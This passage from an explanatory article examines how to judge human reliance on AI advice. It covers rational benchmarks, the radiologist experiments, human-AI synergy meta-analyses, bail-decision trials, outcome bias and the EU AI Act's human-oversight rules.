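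The average obscures the fact that the predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. The harm is strong evidence of error, because a rational user can't expect to do worse with more free information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives the same result in a general model, in which overlap between the human's information and the AI's reduces the benefit but never makes it negative.

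Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how the radiologists had combined their own evidence with the AI's. In log-odds, a rational user adds her own evidence to whatever the AI contributes beyond it, and gives each a weight of 1. In the model that best fitted their estimates, the radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's a weight of 0.26, and treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

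The radiologists thus under-weighted the AI and double-counted the X-ray, by treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own. When the AI put the probability of a condition between 20% and 60%, they tended to raise their estimates, whereas a rational user who had already seen the X-ray would on average have lowered hers. In about 22% of assessments, assuming independence would shift an estimate in the wrong direction. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction moved the radiologists' estimates 4 percentage points further from the experts' verdict, when it should have brought them 8.5 points closer.

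The exact weights depend on the model and on the assumption that radiologists' stated probabilities capture what they saw in the image. The evidence that uncertain predictions did harm depends on neither, because it comes from directly comparing readings with and without the AI. A reliance level couldn't have described the radiologists' mistake, because they gave the AI too little weight overall, yet in some cases the right response to its prediction was to move their estimate in the opposite direction.

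The experiment also shows that a policy that would be best if users were rational may be wrong for a real hospital. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases to assign to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. Many cases would go to a radiologist with the AI if radiologists combined the evidence rationally, but given how they actually behaved, most should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone.

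Blended benchmarks can also detect unused information in decisions that people have already made. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate how much a rational user could gain by combining those decisions with another piece of information. If adding the AI's predictions would still improve a team's final decisions a lot, the team left much of the AI's information unused.

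### Estimating the benchmark

In the hundred-case example, the rational decision-maker knows how accurate the user and the AI are in each of two kinds of case. Real cases rarely fall into so few kinds. Hotel reviews, for example, all have different text, and a researcher who treats each review as its own kind of case has only one result per kind. The rational decision-maker would then always choose whichever of the user and the AI was right, and the benchmark would again grade reliance by outcome.

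Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) deal with this by calculating a range. For the upper bound, they treat every case as unique. For the lower bound, they group similar cases together and use held-out data to check that the groups aren't too small to be reliable. In the example, the upper bound is 90, and grouping by kind of case gives 84. With the upper bound, the attainable gain is ten answers instead of four, and the user's reliance loss becomes 0.40 and her discrimination loss 0.80. Under both bounds, most of her loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, so that conclusion is fairly safe. If the two bounds had led to different conclusions, the researcher would have needed better data to say which problem was larger.

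The framework also needs a first answer, and it assumes that the person formed one and then considered the advice. Someone who copies the AI without thinking, or never looks at its advice, still gets a reliance level, but it doesn't describe a choice between two opinions. Agarwal and colleagues' two-week gap is one way to learn what a person would have said alone, without asking them to commit to an answer just before they see the advice. The gap seems to have worked, since radiologists' estimates moved towards AI predictions they could see but not towards ones they had seen in an earlier session. However, few researchers can bring professionals back four times.

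### When thinking costs something

In a two-step experiment, the user has already done the work of answering by the time she sees the advice, so a benchmark can ignore the effort. At work she may be able to skip it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model someone who sees the AI's advice and its confidence, and then either accepts it or solves the problem herself. She does best for herself by accepting whenever:

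**AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − effort cost ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)**

If effort is given no weight, this is the strategy-graded rule. If effort is weighed against accuracy, she should sometimes accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than she is, even if she knows exactly how accurate both are.

Suppose the user in the example earns £1 for each right answer, loses £1 for each wrong one, and values the effort of solving a case at 30p. A right answer is worth £2 more than a wrong one, so saving 30p of effort makes up for a 15-point drop in accuracy. She is right in 70% of unusual cases, so she should accept the AI's advice there if it is right at least 55% of the time. It is right in 57%, so she should follow it in all cases. Compared with solving the 30 unusual cases herself, this gives her four fewer right answers, which costs her £8,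 but saves £9 of effort.

The effort of gathering information can also change the value of AI advice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models people who receive AI advice before deciding how much information to gather themselves. If gathering information takes effort, the advice can make their final decisions less accurate, because they gather less. A rational user may still be better off overall because of the effort she saves, so this finding is consistent with the result that free information can't hurt her.

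Holstein and colleagues call such deference over-reliance and attribute it to incentives. They propose a bonus for right answers that people work out themselves. In the example, the bonus would have to be about 43p to cancel the effect of effort. They tested two versions with 180 people who classified distorted images with AI advice. A bonus available only when the AI was unsure reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. A flat bonus on every image encouraged people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy.

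When the user in the example follows the AI in every case, whether she over-relies on it depends on whom her errors harm and how much. If an error only costs her the £1 penalty and the £1 she failed to earn, and harms no one else, she has made a sensible choice. If the cases are patients, and a wrong answer harms them by far more than £2, she should have solved the unusual cases herself.

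## Judging reliance by the results of human and AI together

Under the fifth account, reliance is appropriate if the person and the AI perform well together. Wang and colleagues (2008) and Talone (2019) define it by how well the human and the automation perform as a team. One argument for this account is that a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis has little reason to care whether the doctor followed bad advice, rejected good advice or would have made the same mistake alone.

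Judging reliance by joint results has practical advantages over labelling each decision. A researcher can compare people who have the AI with people who don't, so nobody has to commit to a first answer that might anchor them. The comparison also covers effects that RAIR and RSR leave out, such as when a doctor doesn't recheck a wrong diagnosis because the AI agreed with it.

Fok and Weld give an example of what case-level labels can miss. Two people, Avery and Blake, sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time, Blake 50% and the AI 10%. The AI's explanations let both see whether its answer is correct, so they accept its correct answers and sort the other images themselves.

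**Avery:** 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

**Blake:** 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%

Both accept all the correct advice and reject all the incorrect advice, so case-level labels give them the same near-perfect score. An employer who saw only that score wouldn't know that Blake makes two and a half times as many errors. Fok and Weld conclude that overall performance is the better objective for evaluating a human-AI team.

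The example supports that conclusion for an employer, but less clearly for someone studying reliance. Avery's advantage comes entirely from images where the AI doesn't help, so it reflects skill at the task rather than better use of advice. Blake gains more from the AI (5 points, against Avery's 2), so ranking by improvement puts Blake first even though Avery has the higher joint accuracy. A researcher who drops case-level labels therefore still has to decide what to compare the joint result with.

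### Correct overrides minus wrong overrides

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, connect joint accuracy to what people do with advice. They say that a person *adheres* to a recommendation if the final decision matches it, and *overrides* it otherwise. In a yes-or-no task, the final decision is right if the person adheres to a correct recommendation or overrides a wrong one. The AI is right in all the cases where the person adheres to a correct recommendation, and also in those where the person overrides one. As shares of all decisions:

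**Final accuracy = correct adherence + correct overrides**

**AI accuracy = correct adherence + wrong overrides**

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

**Final accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides**

In the hundred-case example, the user overrode the AI 14 times. The AI was wrong in six of those cases and right in eight, so she got 78 answers right, two fewer than the AI. This calculation doesn't use her first answers, so it also works in a one-step design. If her first answers are known, a similar subtraction compares her final score with her score alone. She switched from a wrong answer to a right one 12 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 4 times, so she got eight more right than the 70 she got alone.

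With more than two options, the identity holds only if "correct overrides" means overrides that lead to the right answer.

Schoeffer and colleagues apply their framework to an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the AI was right 67.4% of the time. Participants who saw fixed explanations correctly overrode the AI in 4.1% of decisions and wrongly overrode it in 10.0%, so their accuracy was 5.9 percentage points lower than the AI's. With interactive explanations, both kinds of override were slightly rarer, but participants' accuracy was 6.7 points lower than the AI's.

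The table applies the identity to the user in the example and four others who give the same first answers. The figures for the user who tosses a coin are averages.

| User | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Correct final answers | Compared with the AI alone | Compared with the user alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user in the example | 6 | 8 | 78 | −2 | +8 |
| Tosses a coin in every disagreement | 5 | 10 | 75 | −5 | +5 |
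| Always follows the AI | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | +10 |
| Never follows the AI | 10 | 20 | 70 | −10 | 0 |
| Overrides the AI four times, three of them correctly | 3 | 1 | 82 | +2 | +12 |

### Higher accuracy without better judgment

Someone who can't tell correct advice from incorrect advice can still become more accurate by accepting more of it, provided the AI is right more than half the time. Schoeffer and colleagues give the expected result for a yes-or-no task:

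**Final accuracy = adherence × AI accuracy + (1 − adherence) × (1 − AI accuracy)**

If an AI choosing between two options is right 70% of the time, a person who accepts half its recommendations at random will be right 50% of the time. If a more persuasive interface leads them to accept 90%, they will be right 66% of the time, even though they are no better at judging the advice.

Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical interventions, both starting from that 50%. One makes people more selective, so that they accept only 30% of recommendations, all of them correct. The other makes them accept 90% and wrongly reject the remaining 10%, all of which are correct. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases. The effects would probably be very different if the AI became less accurate, since only the first group has shown any ability to recognise good advice.

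Accepting an AI's advice at random can raise a person's expected accuracy no higher than the AI's own. A person who scores higher than the AI has therefore either used some judgment or been lucky, and luck is a real possibility in small experiments. If an AI is right in seven of ten cases and someone accepts seven of its recommendations at random, they have an 18% chance of doing better than the AI. If the AI is right in 60 of 100 cases and the person accepts 95 recommendations at random, the chance is still 31%.

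People can do better than the AI without being very good at judging its advice, because their correct overrides only have to outnumber their wrong ones. The last user in the table accepts 17 of the AI's 20 wrong recommendations, which gives her an over-reliance rate of 85% on the correctness-only measure and an RSR of 30%. Yet she gets 82 answers correct, more than either she or the AI would get alone. Her case-level scores are poor because she rarely overrides the AI, but the few overrides she makes are mostly correct.

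Overriding too often is harder to make up for. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person overrides it 25 times. At most ten of those overrides can be correct, so at least 15 must be wrong, and the person will get at least five fewer answers right than the AI. To do better than an AI that is right 90% of the time, a person must accept more than 80% of its recommendations. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the person must accept more than 40%.

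Schoeffer and colleagues also define over-reliance across a set of decisions as accepting a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right. The user in the example over-relies by this definition, since she accepts 86 recommendations from an AI that is right in 80 cases, but she slightly under-relies by the decision-theoretic benchmark. Matching adherence to the AI's accuracy is necessary for a perfect score but isn't a good target in itself. In an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, asking people to answer before they saw the advice brought their adherence closer to the AI's accuracy but made final decisions less accurate.

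### Better than the human, or better than both

*Complementarity* usually means that the human and the AI together do better than either would alone, as it does for Fok and Weld. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the two together do better than the AI alone. The definitions agree when the AI is more accurate than the person, as in the hundred-case example, but can differ when the person is more accurate. If a person alone is right 70% of the time, the AI alone 60% and the two together 65%, they meet Schoeffer and colleagues' definition but not Fok and Weld's, because the person would have done better without the AI.

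*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes *augmentation*, in which the human and AI together do better than the human alone, from *synergy*, in which they do better than either the human or the AI alone. The user in the example achieves augmentation but not synergy.

Augmentation is much easier to achieve. The user who tosses a coin in every disagreement gets five more answers right than she would alone, because the AI is usually right when the two disagree. A user with equal RAIR and RSR would need both to exceed only 33% to improve on her own score, but 67% to do better than the AI.

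The threshold for synergy rises as the AI improves. Suppose a stronger model is right in 88 cases, only the user is right in two cases instead of ten, and only the AI is right in 20, as before. The user would now need a RAIR and RSR above 91% to do better than the AI, and even with perfect judgment she would get only two more answers right than it does. Failing to achieve synergy with a very accurate AI is therefore weak evidence that someone relies on it badly.

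The right comparison depends on the decision the result is meant to inform. If a law requires a judge or doctor to decide, the AI can't replace them, so the question is whether it helps them (augmentation). Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend this test where full automation would be unethical or unsafe. If either the human or the AI could do the job alone, the right test is synergy, because without it an organisation would do at least as well using only the better of the two.

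Accuracy may not be the right measure for either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. The user in the example prevents six of the AI's errors and introduces eight of her own. If the errors she prevents are on average more than a third worse than those she introduces, she and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

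### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, with 370 comparisons. To combine results from different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

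Humans and AI together did better than humans alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). On average, the AI helped people, but using whichever of the two was better would have given better results than combining them.

The average combines very different results. The combination outperformed the human alone by 0.46 when the human was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this difference with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

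| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. But part of the difference may arise simply because people who tend to keep their own answers lose little accuracy when they are better than the AI and a lot when they are worse. That tendency alone couldn't explain the 90% accuracy on the bird images, because participants had to recognise many of the AI's errors to reach it.

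The results also depended on the type of task. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 on decisions between fixed options but gained 0.19 on creating open-ended content. The gain is based on only 34 comparisons and isn't significantly different from zero, although it differs significantly from the loss on decisions. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation had no significant effect.

The synergy estimate seems more reliable than the augmentation estimate. Tests for publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals favour positive results, found signs of it for augmentation but not for synergy, so the augmentation figure of 0.64 may be too high. The averages also don't describe all the ways of dividing work between people and AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in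 advance.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, extends the evidence to generative AI and finds the same pattern. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of these, fewer than one in ten, also measured the AI alone, which is necessary to test for synergy. In those, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). This loss is larger than the 0.23 in the earlier analysis, as might be expected if stronger models leave people less to add, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to be sure the difference is real.

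People might do better if they could learn when the AI is right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. The typical study had one session of 30 trials, without practice or feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. Among conditions that showed explanations, human and AI together did better than the better of the two alone by 0.30 with feedback, and worse by 0.31 without it. But the estimate with feedback is based on only 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways.

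Statistical pooling can produce synergy without anyone deciding when to follow advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 fictional patients. Groups of people and AI models diagnosed more accurately than either people or AI models alone, because their different errors tended to cancel out. This result and the statistical blend that outperformed most radiologists suggest that many experiments find no synergy partly because of how people combine the information, and not only because useful information is missing.

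### When nobody sees the other outcome

All these experiments need a right answer for each case, but many real decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe. If a judge releases someone after an arrest, researchers can find out whether police arrest that person again. If the judge sets cash bail instead, they can't find out what the person would have done if released without it. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. For many decisions, it prevents researchers from labeling each case, because they can't tell whether advice such as setting bail was correct.

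In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues address the problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether to release each arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. An algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a formula turns its scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the assessment.

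The study defines an error by what would happen if the defendant were released on a signature bond. Researchers can count the errors in which someone was released and police later arrested them again, but not those in which a judge set cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a researcher can still estimate how much the advice changes the total number of errors. Because the selection is random, the two groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge either correctly releases each of these people or unnecessarily sets cash bail. If the assessment leads to more correct releases, it must therefore lead to equally fewer unnecessary bail decisions:

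**Change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)**

The table gives an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group.

| | Without the assessment | With the assessment | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released and arrested again | 170 | 175 | +5 |
| Released and not arrested again | 530 | 545 | +15 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | Unknown | Unknown | −15 |
| Total errors | Unknown | Unknown | −10 |

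In this example, the assessment prevents a net ten errors per 1,000 cases, although nobody knows how many errors the judge makes with or without it. Whether this is an improvement also depends on how bad each kind of error is. The assessment avoids 15 unnecessary bail decisions but adds five releases of people who are arrested again. If such a release is more than three times as bad as setting unnecessary bail, the assessment makes the overall result worse.

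The method assumes that the assessment affects people only through the judge's decision, so those people mustn't know whether the judge saw it. It also assumes that seeing the assessment in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues try to make this more plausible by analysing only first arrests. Even so, a judge who has seen many assessments might learn to guess the assessment in cases without one, which would make the effect of providing assessments look smaller than it is.

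The interim results cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases where the judge had not seen it and 76% where the judge had, so it had some influence. The share of people released on a signature bond was almost the same in both groups, at about 75%. For new crime, the assessment caused no significant change in either kind of error or in their total. Measuring only agreement would have shown the increase in reliance but not the lack of a detectable benefit.

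Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder, because the algorithm never made decisions. When it recommended release and the judge set bail, no one knows what would have happened if the judge had followed it. The trial therefore gives only a range for the difference. Even so, the range shows that the algorithm alone would set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. The data clearly favour the judge if unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is arrested again. At lower ratios, including equal weights, the data don't show which is better.

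This way of counting errors also leaves out the effect of cash bail. Some people would be arrested again whether or not the judge set bail, and under Ben-Michael and colleagues' definition, setting it for them counts as correct even though it doesn't prevent the arrest. For others, bail might make a new arrest more likely. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose a method that assigns a value to each decision according to what would happen under both release and bail.

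They apply it to a similar trial in Utah with 9,855 cases, where the judges were generally harsher than the algorithm. Judges set cash bail where the algorithm recommended release in 52.7% of all cases decided without the assessment and 46.1% of those decided with it. To judge whether the additional releases were an improvement, the researchers have to assume that they know everything that influenced the judges' decisions. This assumption is more plausible here than usual, because the judges made these first decisions from written files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files.

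## Whether a single decision can be called appropriate

Joint results describe a set of decisions, but most people affected by AI advice experience only one of them, such as a diagnosis or a refused loan. Researchers who disagree about whether to judge reliance case by case or over many cases often confuse this with the question of whether the standard should be what actually happened or what the person could have expected to happen.

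| | Actual outcome | Expected outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **One decision** | Labels based on whether the AI was right, including those behind RAIR and RSR | Strategy-graded reliance |
| **A record** | Joint results; discrimination and response bias | Trust that matches capability; the rational benchmark |

Some of these placements are approximate. RAIR and RSR are rates over many cases, but they belong in the top row because each case is judged separately before the rates are calculated. Signal detection starts from similar labels, but its two measures require a record of many decisions because a single acceptance can't show how readily someone accepts advice. The best cutoff, however, depends on expected results. The trust account evaluates an attitude, but by comparing it with how well the system can be expected to perform over a class of cases.

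The user in the hundred-case example gets a different verdict in each cell. Suppose one of the four times she gave up a right answer was in a typical case. That switch was a mistake judged by its outcome, but a good choice given what she could expect, because the AI is right in 16 of the 18 typical disagreements. Overall, she got 78 answers right, which is more than she would have alone but fewer than the AI. Compared with the rational benchmark, she followed the AI slightly too rarely and often in the wrong cases.

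Fok and Weld's example of two identical loan applications is a reason not to judge decisions by their actual outcomes. Single decisions can still be judged, since the loan officer faced the same odds on both applications and made a reasonable choice each time.

### What averages leave out

Schemmer and colleagues imagine a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer without help but misses it after accepting an AI's wrong advice. Suppose the patient asks whether her doctor treated her properly, and the hospital replies that its doctors make fewer mistakes with the AI than without it. Even if that is true and justifies buying the AI, the hospital has not answered her question.

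Whether deferring to the AI was appropriate depends on what the doctor knew. If the scan clearly showed a tumour and the doctor dropped the diagnosis only because the AI disagreed, the doctor made an avoidable mistake. If the scan was ambiguous and the AI had been right in 16 of the last 18 disagreements of that kind, deferring to it was reasonable, even though it harmed the patient. She might deserve compensation either way, but the doctor's judgment was at fault only in the first case. Her complaint is therefore a good reason to judge single decisions, but not a reason to judge them by their outcomes.

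Averages can also hide rare, serious errors. Suppose 50 of 10,000 patients have cancer. Doctors working alone miss five of them and wrongly diagnose 495 healthy people, so they are right in 95% of cases. With an AI, they miss 15 and wrongly diagnose 385. Accuracy rises to 96%, but missed cancers triple. If missing a cancer is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm, the AI has made things worse.

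A record that weighted errors by their seriousness would reveal this, so the example counts against simple averages more than against records. But weighting can't help with errors that the record doesn't contain. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of being absent from any given hundred. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases, and that the errors were especially concerning for rare cancers and atypical patients. An expert who examines a single dangerous recommendation can recognise the problem long before it affects an average.

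An average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose all 30 unusual cases in the example come from a minority group for which the AI's developers had little data.

| Policy | Right for the majority (70 cases) | Right for the minority (30 cases) | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never follow the AI | 49 (70%) | 21 (70%) | 70 |
| Always follow the AI | 63 (90%) | 17 (57%) | 80 |
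| Follow the AI only for the majority | 63 (90%) | 21 (70%) | 84 |

Always following the AI gives the majority 14 more right answers and the minority four fewer. Another AI that was right in 80% of cases in each group would have the same overall score, without that difference.

One decision cannot show whether a system burdens some groups more than others. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds were hit disproportionately. One student's lowered grade could not have revealed that pattern, but keeping a separate record for each group would.

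Human review of individual cases won't necessarily correct such a pattern either. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so lack of information may not have been the only problem.

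Training is a better reason to look at single cases. A user who learns only that she got 78 answers right doesn't know what to change. Looking at the four cases where she gave up a right answer might show her that most of them were unusual. But she also needs to know how similar cases turned out, or she may learn the wrong lesson from bad luck. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* cites research finding that basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when the loss was too narrow to be informative.

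### Judging choices by luck

The students in Baron and Hershey's first experiment rated the same medical decision more highly when it turned out well. Each student rated 15 cases, with matching cases placed as far apart as possible. In 140 comparisons between a success and a matching failure, students rated the successful decision higher in 44%, the failed one higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier ratings, so the experiment probably understated the effect.

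Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect their ratings. Seven said no but still rated successful decisions more highly.

The students might have suspected that the doctors knew more than the descriptions revealed, which would have made a bad outcome fair evidence of a bad decision. So Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with simple gambles and told participants to assume that a fair roulette wheel had determined the results. In one case, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A user who rejects an AI's advice and then learns that the AI was right is in a similar position to the man who would have won had he gambled.

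The 2023 replication showed each of its 692 participants only one version of the heart operation, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating. On the original scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. This gap of 1.36 is larger than the original 0.90, but the two are hard to compare because the studies had different designs. The replication used only one scenario and had no version that left out the outcome, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

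Most participants in the replication, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, thought that outcomes should count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), their average answer was above 4 in every condition. Perhaps they were applying a standard they believed in, and "bias" is the wrong word. But they answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been justifying the rating they had just given. The 44 people who said outcomes shouldn't count also rated successes more highly than failures (1.71 compared with 0.96). And even if most people endorse the standard, a doctor can't use it to make a decision, because the outcome isn't known yet.

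Judging overseers by outcomes could also discourage them from disagreeing with an AI. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences if its recommendation turns out to be correct. In the hundred-case example, the user should keep her own answer in the 12 unusual disagreements, but the AI is right in four of them. A manager who reprimanded her for every wrong override would reprimand her for four of these 12 good decisions.

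Outcomes are still evidence of how a reviewer decides, but a single outcome is usually weak evidence. Suppose one reviewer in ten tosses a coin whenever they disagree with the AI, and the others are careful and right in 80% of disagreements. If a reviewer gets one disagreement wrong, the probability that they toss coins rises from 10% to 22%. If they get 15 out of 30 wrong, it rises to about 99%. A manager could reasonably investigate after the first error, but would need a record more like the longer one to conclude that the reviewer was careless.

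### Errors that people can and can't detect

Talone's distinction between systematic and random errors, which Schemmer and colleagues adopt, helps explain when a single decision can be a mistake in its own right, because people can learn to recognise only systematic errors.

If an AI is more accurate than the person using it and all of its errors are random, the best policy is always to follow it. Someone who overrides it once and happens to be right has still departed from that policy. A single decision can be called appropriate here only because it follows an appropriate policy, regardless of the details of the case.

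When the details of a case can help a user detect the AI's errors, whether her decision is appropriate can depend on whether she knows what to look for. Suppose, as before, that the AI answers "yes" in five of the 12 unusual disagreements and is right in four of those five, but is wrong in all seven where it answers "no". A user who doesn't know this should keep her own answer in all 12. If she learns the pattern and still keeps her own answer in the five "yes" cases, those five decisions are now mistakes, even if her behaviour and its results are the same as before.

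Whether an error is random or systematic depends on what someone can observe. A doctor who knows a patient's medical history might recognise an error that would look random to a colleague who has only the X-ray. It would be unfair to blame the colleague for missing it, unless the history was readily available and the colleague didn't look. A fair judgement of a decision considers both what the person knew and what they could reasonably have found out.

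A policy can be mistaken even when each decision under it looks reasonable. On the *Royal Majesty*, the receiver was very unlikely to have failed in any particular hour, so an officer who skipped one check against a second source took little risk, provided that someone made the check an hour later. But the failure persisted until someone noticed it, and because nobody made the check, it lasted about 33 hours when it could have lasted one. The risk of skipping one check depended on what the officers did at the others, so it makes more sense to judge how often they checked rather than each decision alone.

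### When the two standards agree

Expected and actual outcomes lead to the same verdict when a person can verify the advice before acting on it. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that says whether there is a route through a maze and draws the route it has found. Anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If it doesn't, the answer "yes" is certainly right, and rejecting it would be a mistake by either standard. If the line crosses a wall, the two standards can again lead to different verdicts, because there might be another route that the AI didn't draw.

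In some tasks, no amount of checking can make the standards agree on every case. Fok and Weld point out that a person's age might help predict whether they will commit another crime, but nobody can predict reoffending perfectly. A judge who makes the best possible use of the evidence will still release some people who reoffend.

Luck has less effect over many cases. If the user follows the AI in typical disagreements and keeps her own answer in unusual ones, she can expect to be right in 24 of the 30. Labels based on outcomes would count about six of her choices as mistakes, even though each was the best available. Because of luck, her score in another 30 disagreements of the same kinds would usually vary between 20 and 28 (67% to 93%). In 3,000 disagreements, it would usually fall between 79% and 81%.

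A long record is less reliable if the errors have a common cause. If one software fault produces 500 wrong recommendations, those 500 errors provide little more evidence of how often such faults occur than a single error would. The record would also need to cover enough different faults, which could take years.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a system's provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output. The provider must also enable them to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation".

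The awareness requirement concerns a tendency, which only a record of many decisions can show, while the override requirement concerns single decisions. Neither specifies when an overseer ought to accept the AI's advice, and the article doesn't set a maximum rate of over-reliance. An overseer could know about automation bias, have the power to override and still accept every wrong recommendation. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* adds that proving the bias had affected a decision would often be hard, because nobody may know what the right decision would have been without it.

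The power to override is in some tension with the idea that only results over many cases matter. If an AI is much more accurate than its overseers and its errors are random, a hospital would get the best results by forbidding them to override it. Article 14 seems to rule this out for high-risk systems, since overseers must be able to reject the output in any particular case. The power to override may still be a sensible safeguard, because errors that look random today may not look random when something unusual happens.

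For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in public places, the article also requires at least two competent people to verify each identification separately before anyone acts on it. This rule applies to every case, whatever the system's average accuracy. Lawmakers can make exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

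These obligations don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk systems in listed areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

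The EDPS paper does not interpret the law, but it says more about what oversight should achieve. It calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. These definitions are close to the joint-results account, but they cover more than accuracy.

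The paper also sets out four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from work by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, the authority to override them, and intentions that fit the role. An inspector can check these conditions before knowing how any case turns out, which isn't possible for an effect on outcomes.

The EDPS gives the example of an algorithm that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to change a classification, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. An adviser who accepted a wrong classification under such a manager might have had no real choice, so calling that decision over-reliance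 would blame the adviser for the manager's rule.

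## Whether people rely too much or on the wrong cases

An organisation whose staff make too many errors with an AI could encourage them to follow it more or less often, or help them recognise when it is wrong. Encouragement helps only if they follow it too often or too rarely. The user in the hundred-case example loses more by following the AI in the wrong cases than by following it the wrong number of times, but experiments with real people don't all show this pattern.

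### Older experiments, reanalysed

Guo and colleagues reanalysed published experiments using their two losses, one from how often people follow the AI and one from which cases they follow it in. In the oldest experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI, a simple classifier based on word counts, was right 87% of the time, while people alone were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing.

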